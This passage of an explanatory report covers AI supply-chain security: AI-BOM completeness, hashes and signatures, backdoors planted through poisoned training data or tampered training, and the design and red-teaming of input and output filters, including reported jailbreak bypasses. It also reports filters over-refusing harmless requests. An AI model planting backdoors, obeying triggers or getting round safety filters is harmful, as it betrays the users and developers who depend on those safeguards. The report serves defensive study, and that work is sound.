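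A field also counts as present whatever it contains, so a publisher who invents a dataset name will score higher than one who leaves the field blank. Almost every AI-BOM had a description of the model, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text. The category scores suggest that the placeholders received full credit. Adding a licence raised a model's score by about 2.8 points before penalties, and the formula doesn't check whether the licence is the right one.

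OWASP presents the score as a way to evaluate an AI-BOM's "quality and coverage", but it measures coverage, not quality. The fields that Erfan and colleagues tallied also don't include a hash of the weights or a signature, the two G7 fields that are easiest to verify, so a model could score well without either.

The low scores are not entirely the publishers' fault, because the generator probably fails to extract some information that the model cards contain. Seven fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics, were empty in all 97,940 AI-BOMs. Yet in the *AI Transparency Atlas* sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, more than 90% covered evaluation metrics. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in the generator's extraction could affect which fields appear. The model card figure of 19.51% therefore reflects both the content of the cards and the tool's ability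 to extract it.

Among models whose publishers cited a paper and named a dataset, 49% of the AI-BOMs described technical limitations, compared with 7% among models whose publishers did neither. The same tool processed both groups, so the difference must come mostly from what the publishers wrote.

The results may also change as the tool improves. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) announced plans for better extraction, field checks and scoring. The results apply only to AI-BOMs that a tool generated from public pages. Erfan and colleagues did not study private inventories, which could be much more complete because a firm knows details of its own assistant that no public page contains, such as its system prompt and connectors.

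### Why many fields stay empty

The people who extended SPDX to AI expected many gaps. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), several of whom took part, describe the work in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*. The volunteer group began in 2021 and met weekly. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 different participants, only 20 of whom attended more than six.

The group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36, although the paper's separate counts, 20 for models and 18 for datasets, add up to 38. Each field had to be relevant and possible to represent, and the group had to agree that it was necessary. Only 11 fields are required, five for models and six for datasets, so an AI-BOM can conform to the standard with most of the AI fields empty.

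This was deliberate. Early drafts tried to capture every detail of an AI system, and practitioners objected because most organisations don't keep records that detailed. An engineer at a startup told the researchers that documentation was usually a low priority there, which later meant spending a lot of time on explanations. A full AI-BOM for a self-driving car could take up several gigabytes. The group settled for less detail in several places, such as using a single field for known biases instead of trying to list every possible kind.

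Some of the information isn't accessible. Even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, image datasets that researchers have used for years, lack full documentation of where their data came from. A developer who trained a model on ImageNet can name the dataset in an AI-BOM but can't give its complete origins.

Several people who had shaped the group's first drafts left when their employers' priorities changed, and important work remained unfinished. Participants also kept proposing to add, remove or reword fields, often for vague reasons. The group responded by letting a rotating core of members make decisions and by requiring every proposal to meet the group's acceptance criteria.

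When a large multinational software company tried the specification in 2024, it could automatically fill 40% of the fields for third-party models, using web pages and interfaces such as Hugging Face's. Someone would have to find the other 60% by hand or leave it blank. This is one company's experience, but it is consistent with the gaps reported in the Hugging Face study. The group also replaced free text with structured values in fields such as energy consumption, after a question at a conference about whether software could search them.

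### What a partial inventory can do

An incomplete AI-BOM may still be useful. CISA writes that organisations with SBOMs respond to new vulnerabilities significantly faster than those without. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, makes a similar claim for AI systems. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite earlier research in which SBOMs shortened the time needed to fix flaws. None of these sources gives a figure for AI-BOMs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

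An incomplete inventory can still be useful. For example, a firm with 200 AI applications might have an inventory that names the base model for 150 of them. If someone finds malicious code in the files of a popular base model, the firm can check those 150 in minutes and investigate only the other 50 by hand. Without an inventory, it would have to investigate all 200 by hand.

This works only if the firm knows which 50 are missing. If a blank field looks the same as "no base model", the firm may wrongly conclude that those applications are safe. CISA therefore asks authors to state whether a missing value is unknown or withheld. The firm can then investigate the systems marked "unknown" and ask the supplier about them.

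The generated AI-BOMs are most complete in the fields needed for a quick search. All 97,940 had a name, a version and a package URL, a standard identifier that software can look up in vulnerability databases. But Erfan and colleagues' tally does not include a field for the base model. If an AI-BOM does not record the base model, a search for a flawed model could miss compressed or fine-tuned copies under other names, and Hugging Face has a great many of these.

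A search also works best for a flaw in a particular component and version, such as Log4Shell. But every language model is vulnerable to prompt injection to some extent, and there is no patched version to install, so searching the inventory for affected models would return every system that contains one. The firm would learn more from the data flow and component fields, if someone has completed them carefully, because they can show which assistants read text from strangers and can also send messages or change files.

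## Can documents and inventories expose a poisoned or malicious model?

An accurate inventory identifies which model a firm has, but that model may still be malicious. Documents and inventories can expose a model that someone altered after its release if the firm has a trustworthy record of the original. They are nearly useless against a flaw already in the model when its developer published it.

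Suppose the firm with the email assistant downloads an open-weight model. Someone may have swapped the weights after the developer released them. The download may include a file that runs code when the firm loads it. The repository may belong to an impostor who chose a name resembling the developer's or took over a name the developer abandoned. The model may also have a backdoor, planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can plant one by adding documents to the training data.

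### How hashes and signatures work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash.

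To check a download, the firm computes the file's hash and compares it with the one the developer published. Large models come in several files, so the developer publishes a hash for each. Nathanson and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. When they changed one byte in one file, their loading program rejected it because the hash no longer matched.

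An attacker who can replace the weights on a download page can often replace the published hash beside them, so the comparison would show no mismatch. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys, a private one that the developer keeps secret and a public one that anyone can have. The developer computes the hash of the file (or of the list of hashes) and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. The firm computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

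Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* that attackers can also forge an unsigned AI-BOM.

The firm also needs to know that the public key belongs to the developer. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes Sigstore, a system that helps by issuing signing credentials and keeping a public log of signatures. Anyone can add entries to the log, but nobody can remove them without being detected.

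A valid signature proves that a file is unchanged since the key's owner signed it, but the owner may have been dishonest or careless, and the model may still behave badly. The table applies this to the four threats.

| Threat | Model card | Hash | Signature | File scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights swapped after release | No sign of the change | Doesn't match the original | Invalid | Usually finds nothing, because the new weights are also just numbers |
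| File that runs code when loaded | No sign of the code | Matches if the publisher released the file that way | Valid if the publisher signed it | Finds the code if the scanner recognizes it |
| Look-alike or abandoned name | May be a perfect copy | Matches the impostor's list but not the original developer's | Valid only for the impostor's key | May find malicious code but not the false identity |
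| Backdoor from training data | Normal test results | Matches | Valid | Finds nothing |

### Swapped weights and reused names

A firm can reliably catch swapped weights if it records the model's hash when it approves the model and checks the hash every time the model is loaded. Hashes help less with the many compressed or fine-tuned copies on Hugging Face, because a harmless copy won't match the original's hash any more than a malicious one will. The firm can only check such a copy against a hash from whoever made it, which means trusting that person.

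Names identify models less reliably. Nathanson and colleagues list look-alike models and providers as threats, and the fake Privacy Filter with its copied card was an example. The takeover of an abandoned name could be harder to notice. Software usually fetches a model by its account name and model name. If the developer deletes the account and the platform lets someone else register the name, the firm's unchanged code will fetch the new owner's files, and an AI-BOM that lists only a name and a version will still look correct.

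The firm can avoid this by putting the expected hash in the code that fetches the model, so that the download fails if the files change. Keeping its own copy of the approved files is even simpler.

A firm that rents a model through an API can do none of this, because it never receives the weights to hash. Spoczynski and colleagues point out that a provider could serve a smaller model than the one it advertises. The firm can send the same prompts every week and look for changes in the answers, which might reveal a crude substitution. But providers also update their models for legitimate reasons, and a backdoor would not show up unless one of the prompts contained the trigger.

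### Files that run code

Some model formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. This code can do damage before the model answers any prompts. Nathanson and colleagues note that software built on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, inherits this risk. They cite a 2024 investigation by the security firm JFrog into malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face that targeted data scientists.

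A firm can scan for such code or refuse any format that can contain it. Hugging Face does some scanning, but an attacker can keep changing the code until the scanner no longer recognizes it as malicious. Refusing the format doesn't require recognizing malicious code. Nathanson and colleagues wrote a loading program that accepts only formats meant to hold no executable code, such as safetensors. It blocked an unsafe test file because of the file's type, but they tried only one such file, so the test doesn't measure how reliable the approach is.

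A safe file format protects only the weights. The fake Privacy Filter delivered its malware through a separate script, and it reached Hugging Face's trending list despite the site's checks.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, face a similar problem with models for TensorFlow, another framework. They load every model in TensorFlow's safe mode inside an isolated container, but acknowledge that this may not be enough if an attacker bypasses the safe mode. They also use Trivy to scan the container software for known vulnerabilities, but a clean scan is not evidence that the model file is safe.

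An AI-BOM could record the results of such checks, but support for this in the standards has developed slowly. In October 2025, Nathanson and colleagues compared their own list of checks with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 and found no dedicated place in either for loading rules or for the results of scans and behavioural tests.

### How few documents it takes

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more of it, and the threat seemed to shrink as models grew.

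Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They ran each combination three times and added some runs with larger or smaller amounts of clean text, training 72 models in total.

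The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks produced increases of more than 200. Without the trigger, the models' output was normal.

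For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of the text, as in the earlier work, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The pattern also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This matters for a firm that fine-tunes its assistant on supplier emails, because outsiders wrote part of its training data.

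These results have limits. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour, and it's unclear whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. Leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally do before release. They also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. That may not be very hard, since they cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

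A model card would probably not reveal a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, since the developer's tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. An AI-BOM might correctly name a web dataset with hundreds of millions of documents without showing that 250 of them are poisoned.

Tests on the finished model are not yet a good substitute for documentation. Nathanson and colleagues tried a probe that uses the probabilities a model assigns to certain texts to look for signs of contaminated training data. It scored 0.646 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught half of the contaminated cases. The trial had only 30 samples, and the researchers recommend using such probes to decide what to investigate, not to approve a model.

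### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

An attacker who trains the model has far more control than one who adds documents to the web. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that such an attacker can sometimes hide a backdoor from every practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a backdoor key. With the key, it can take any application x and make a slightly different application x′, perhaps by changing the last digits of the loan amount, so that the backdoored model h̃ reverses its decision:

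h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where +1 means approve and −1 means reject. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from an honestly trained model.

The first of their two main results applies to any classifier, but only against a tester who can send inputs and see outputs without looking inside the model. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature. A tester without the key can't produce one, and so can't find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ. This depends on the signature scheme being secure, as does using signatures to protect model files. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that this type of backdoor can survive further training, so the bank can't count on removing it by training the model a little more.

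In the second result, the tester can inspect the complete model, including its weights and training data, and still can't tell whether it has a backdoor. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and does not extend to large language models. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as some involving high-dimensional lattices.

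In the second result, the dishonest company uses the agreed training data and follows the agreed algorithm, but tampers with the random numbers the algorithm uses. An AI-BOM could therefore list the data, code and settings accurately without revealing the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers generate them jointly. The company would then have to prove that it ran the training correctly. The proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and it doesn't help much when the customer is paying for expertise and there is no agreed algorithm to verify.

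Later work has extended the result for both attack and defence. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In 2025, Goldwasser and other researchers proposed a defence that removes backdoors without first detecting them.

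Kaneko's own result is more encouraging, but concerns only attackers who work through poisoned data. The hidden rule that decides whether an input is a trigger then reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If ordinary training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with a similar set of examples can run the same training and learn it too. In symbols, let S be the labelled examples, Train(S) the resulting model, and B a check of whether the backdoor fires on an input x. The defender's copy of the rule is

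h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

It is wrong about as often as the backdoor misfires. An attacker cannot plant a rule this way if it is too complex for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule and 10,000 trigger examples, the planted backdoors were 86–94% accurate at telling triggers from other inputs, and the defender's reconstructions were 85–93% accurate. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, neither did better than guessing. On three published attacks, the backdoors were 79–90% accurate and the reconstructions 80–88%.

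However, the defender needs representative examples of triggers, and a firm that has just downloaded a model has none. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing tool to search the models for likely triggers. The defender could usually reconstruct rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but mostly failed with ten. The search also started from the backdoor's exact malicious response, which a real firm would not know. The result is most useful after an incident, when investigators have seen the backdoor at work and can collect examples.

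### Attested training records

Because finished models are so hard to inspect, some researchers have tried to record how developers make them. An attestation is a signed statement that a step, such as a training run, used certain inputs and produced a certain output. Anyone with the right public key can check the signature.

AIBoMGen is a prototype training service that produces these records automatically:

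1. The developer uploads a dataset, a base model and the training settings, but can't run any other code on the service.
2. The service trains the model in an isolated container and records the software environment.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs, signs the hashes, and produces a signed AI-BOM in CycloneDX format.
4. A customer checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the files they received.

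The AI-BOM step took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The main drawback is that the service runs only a few approved types of TensorFlow job, so the firm could not use it to train its email assistant. Customers also have to trust the service's operator and the single key that signs every record.

Atlas reduces the need to trust the operator by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. The hardware can also sign a description of the software that is running there. Atlas links the records for successive steps by placing the hash of each earlier record in the next one. In simplified form, the record for step i is

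rᵢ = Sign(H(inputs), H(outputs), H(rᵢ₋₁)),

where H is the hash function. If someone later changes the record for data preparation, its hash no longer matches the one in the training record.

In preliminary tests on two fairly small language models, Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training. It is not ready for the largest models, though, because developers train these on graphics processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that support for attesting such chips was still a challenge. They also leave out physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Vandendriessche and colleagues consider the omission of side-channel attacks serious because researchers have repeatedly found such weaknesses in Intel's protected environments.

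Laminator also uses protected hardware, but to support the claims in a model card. Vandendriessche and colleagues say it produces cards with attestations about a model's training, its behaviour in use and its statistical properties. Readers would no longer have to trust the developer to report the results accurately, although the developer would still choose the tests.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed records that link the training data, code, settings and weights to the software that runs the finished model. The paper does not measure the overhead of these records, but it notes that signing very large datasets is difficult and suggests checking only a sample of the data. If an attacker alters 250 documents, a firm that checks a random 1% of all documents has a 92% chance of finding at least one altered document (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). If it checks 0.1%, the chance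 falls to 22%.

Even a complete check finds only documents that someone changed after the developer first hashed them. TAIBOM, which Safronov and colleagues present as a way to detect poisoning, can therefore detect only this kind. If the 250 documents were already on the web when the developer collected the data, every hash will match and every signature will be valid. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in AIBoMGen, which can reject malformed data but not well-formed data with malicious content. Neither system records enough to rule out the tampering with random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, unless someone also attests to where those numbers came from.

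An attested record is more useful once someone has discovered the poison by other means. Investigators can then trace which models used the dataset, including those fine-tuned from an affected model. But the records of those models will still carry valid signatures, and Safronov and colleagues leave how to revoke them to future work.

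## How do input and output filters work?

Input and output filters examine individual requests and answers while the assistant is running and can stop them, whereas model cards, inventories and signatures describe a model before anyone uses it.

### One request

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant which cleaning products in a supplier's catalogue shouldn't be stored together. The assistant's code sends the question to the input filter, along with the catalogue if the firm filters fetched documents. The filter returns a score for each category it covers, such as violence or chemical weapons. A question about chemicals that react badly may score higher for chemical weapons, but the code passes it to the model if the score is below the threshold.

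The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An output filter can wait for the complete answer, which gives it the most evidence but keeps the employee waiting. It can also score the growing answer after every token and stop the model as soon as the score crosses the threshold. This lets the employee start reading immediately, but they may see the beginning of an answer that the filter later blocks.

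The surrounding code has to act promptly when a filter flags something. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe a test in which one participant appeared to have bypassed their filters completely. They traced the success to a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

When a filter raises an alarm, the code can refuse the request, send it to a less capable model, or just record the event. *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, a page in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, describes a choice between "Block" and "Detect (no action)". Customers can use the second setting to count false alarms before they turn on blocking. However, an auditor who checks only that the filter is on could miss that it blocks nothing.

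Filtering both input and output makes an attack harder to disguise. An attacker can word a request in countless ways, but the answer has to contain usable information, which the output filter can look for. If the attacker tells the model to answer in code, the input filter may catch that instruction, as Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to do.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest filters are lists of forbidden words and patterns, such as a pattern that matches any 16-digit number that could be a payment card number. They use almost no computing power, and anyone can see why they blocked something. But they miss paraphrases and translations, and they can't distinguish a threat to kill someone from a question about how to kill a frozen program.

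A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, then scores new text. It can recognize a harmful request worded in a way it has never seen, but it may fail on kinds of request that its examples didn't cover. Classifiers range from very small models to fairly large language models fine-tuned for this job.

Cloud providers sell classification as a ready-made service. AWS offers Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which has content filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. They check prompts and responses, but not the reasoning that some models write before they answer. A higher service tier also checks comments and variable names in code. According to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, one statement can fall into several categories with different levels of confidence, for example high for hate and low for insults.

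A firm can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge, by giving it the policy and asking whether a text violates it. The firm needs no training data and can change the policy by editing the instructions. The drawback is cost, since a second large model has to process everything. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three judges based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One got only instructions, another reasoned before deciding, and the third got 32 examples. The classifiers, which they built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more attacks than any of the judges, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run.

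### Probes

Probes are nearly free, even though they can be as accurate as some classifiers, because they reuse work that the main model has already done. As the model processes each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

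where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, estimate that a probe on the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. But a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a firm that uses a model through an API can't add one and has to rely on the provider.

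### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks flags 95 and misses five. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the rate is 0.05%, it raises about 500 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in six is real. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each alarm, the review would take about 840 hours at the higher rate and about 50 at the lower.

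In general, if a share π of requests are attacks, and the filter catches a share t of attacks and has a false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Raising a filter's threshold lowers its false positive rate but usually also lowers the share of attacks it catches. A firm that wants to cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% and still catch 95% of attacks therefore generally needs a better filter. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and more varied training data all improved detection at a fixed false positive rate.

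Vendors don't always give customers a numerical threshold. AWS offers None, Low, Medium and High for each category, with separate settings for prompts and responses. "High" means more filtering, so it corresponds to a lower score threshold. A firm can't tell from these labels how many of its employees' questions the filter will block, so it has to measure this on its own traffic.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then tried different combinations of thresholds for the input and output filters and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. For example, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. An earlier prototype, built without such limits, refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

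### Constitutional Classifiers

The filters in these experiments are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The chemical weapons version allows explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The list of allowed topics matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because without it the classifier tends to treat everything about chemistry as dangerous.

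Real examples of people asking for help with chemical weapons are scarce, so Sharma and colleagues generated their training data from the constitution:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the allowed and forbidden categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped into the data.
3. Automated tools translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite some of them with known jailbreak techniques.
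4. A language model invents further attacks, some of them spread over several turns.
5. The developers add ordinary requests, so that the classifier also learns what harmless use looks like.

The input classifier makes a single judgement about the request. The output classifier has a harder task, because after every token it must predict whether the complete answer will be harmful. If z_t is its raw score at token t, its prediction at token T during training is

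p = (1 − ω) · σ(z_T) + ω · max σ(z_t), with t ≤ T.

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At first, the classifier is trained on each position's own score, which keeps learning stable. Later, it is trained only on the highest score up to that position. This matches how the filter works in use, because one high score ends the answer.

To test the prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another model compared each answer with those of an unguarded model and graded it by how much of their key information it contained.

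None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and none contained more than five answers that matched the unguarded model's level of detail. This is good evidence that the prototype was hard to bypass, but its 44% refusal rate made it unusable.

The improved classifiers were much more practical. They reduced the success rate from 86% to below 5% on a set of attacks that included techniques absent from their training. They added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on claude.ai and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal figure depends on what the constitution covers. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the prototype's constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The increase in refusals was also more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic,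 so these filters would affect a chemical company more than a law firm.

### The 2026 version

The first generation of filters checked requests and answers separately, so an attacker could define a code in the request and get an answer that looked harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It cost 50% more to run than the two filters.

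They then made the system cheaper by using two stages. A small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share r of exchanges, the average cost is

c₁ + r · c₂.

In Cunningham and colleagues' first two-stage system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the system used about 43% of the compute needed to run the large classifier every time. The first stage can raise many false alarms because flagged traffic is only passed to the large classifier for another check. OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage screens for sensitive topics, such as biology, while theirs screens for jailbreak attempts.

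The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe. Training such a probe is tricky because the label describes the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and an ordinary training method would teach the probe to be suspicious of those too. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't stop an answer. They then weight the training error at each token t by

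w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s),

where z̄_t is the averaged score at t and the sum covers every scored position s. Tokens where the probe sees nothing harmful get very little weight. The probe can therefore treat a harmless opening as harmless without much penalty, but a confident false alarm is costly.

When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The system combines the two raw scores:

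z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

The combination works better than either part because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (attacks by people hired or invited to test the system), the combination had a lower attack success rate than two external classifiers used together. However, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights for this comparison on the same exchanges, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is. The probe alone also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

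### Cost and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with human attackers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost compared with the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
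| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reported 40-fold cost reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four, and the reduction is about 29-fold relative to the old pair of filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, so a developer that runs its own model now has little reason to reject this kind of filter because of cost.

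The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The filter ran in the background, and Cunningham and colleagues counted the share of all queries it would have blocked. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, although Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as the rate on harmless queries. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05% and may be lower.

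Anthropic also calls the result an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop from the old pair of filters in the table is much smaller, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. These figures come from different periods and models, so small differences between them don't mean much.

### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. They worry about these most because someone without expertise would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. If a jailbreak has an independent 60% chance of giving a usable answer for each step of a ten-step project, the chance of getting usable answers for all ten is about 0.6%.

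Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final 2026 system. Cunningham and colleagues reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single attack that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The one high-risk vulnerability took its discoverer 30 hours to find and yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions. It might count as universal under the paper's looser definition, which requires answers to only a majority of questions.

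The claim also covers only what these people found in the time they had. No participant in the bug bounty found a universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but testers found too few for a confident ranking. They found one in 198,000 queries, and at the old pair's rate they would have found about four. The organizers had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards since the earlier tests. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence for exchange classifiers, with eight vulnerabilities in almost a million queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair.

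### One model with different filters

Anthropic uses filters like these to control who can use which of a model's abilities. On September 1, 2026, it released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is available to the public, while vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, which has some of the biology and cybersecurity filters relaxed.

Anthropic describes a two-stage design for the cybersecurity filter, similar to the final 2026 system. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model helps decide whether to block the exchanges the probe flags. When an exchange is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. The filter triggered consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The filter therefore accounts for the whole difference in cyber ability between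 the two products.

Deciding what to block is difficult because attackers and defenders often do the same things. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Writing ransomware is prohibited, and fixing a known flaw is benign. Penetration testing, in which a firm pays someone to break into its systems, is high-risk dual use because the text of a request doesn't show whether the firm has agreed to the test. Anthropic therefore verifies some users and relaxes the relevant filters for them. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it planned to let selected biology researchers use Fable 5 without the biology filters but with the cybersecurity filters on.

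In the public version, Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. At launch, the filters on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is far more noticeable than the 0.05% of queries reported for Sonnet 4.5, though sessions and queries aren't directly comparable. The filters blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about health.

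Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the biology filter in August. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model fell by about 85%. A practical advantage of written rules is that the developer can change the policy in plain language and then rebuild the filter from it. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but the post gives no figure for missed attacks.

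A reported weakness in a filter can affect everyone's access to a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government responded to their report with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the bypass exposed none of Fable 5's special abilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

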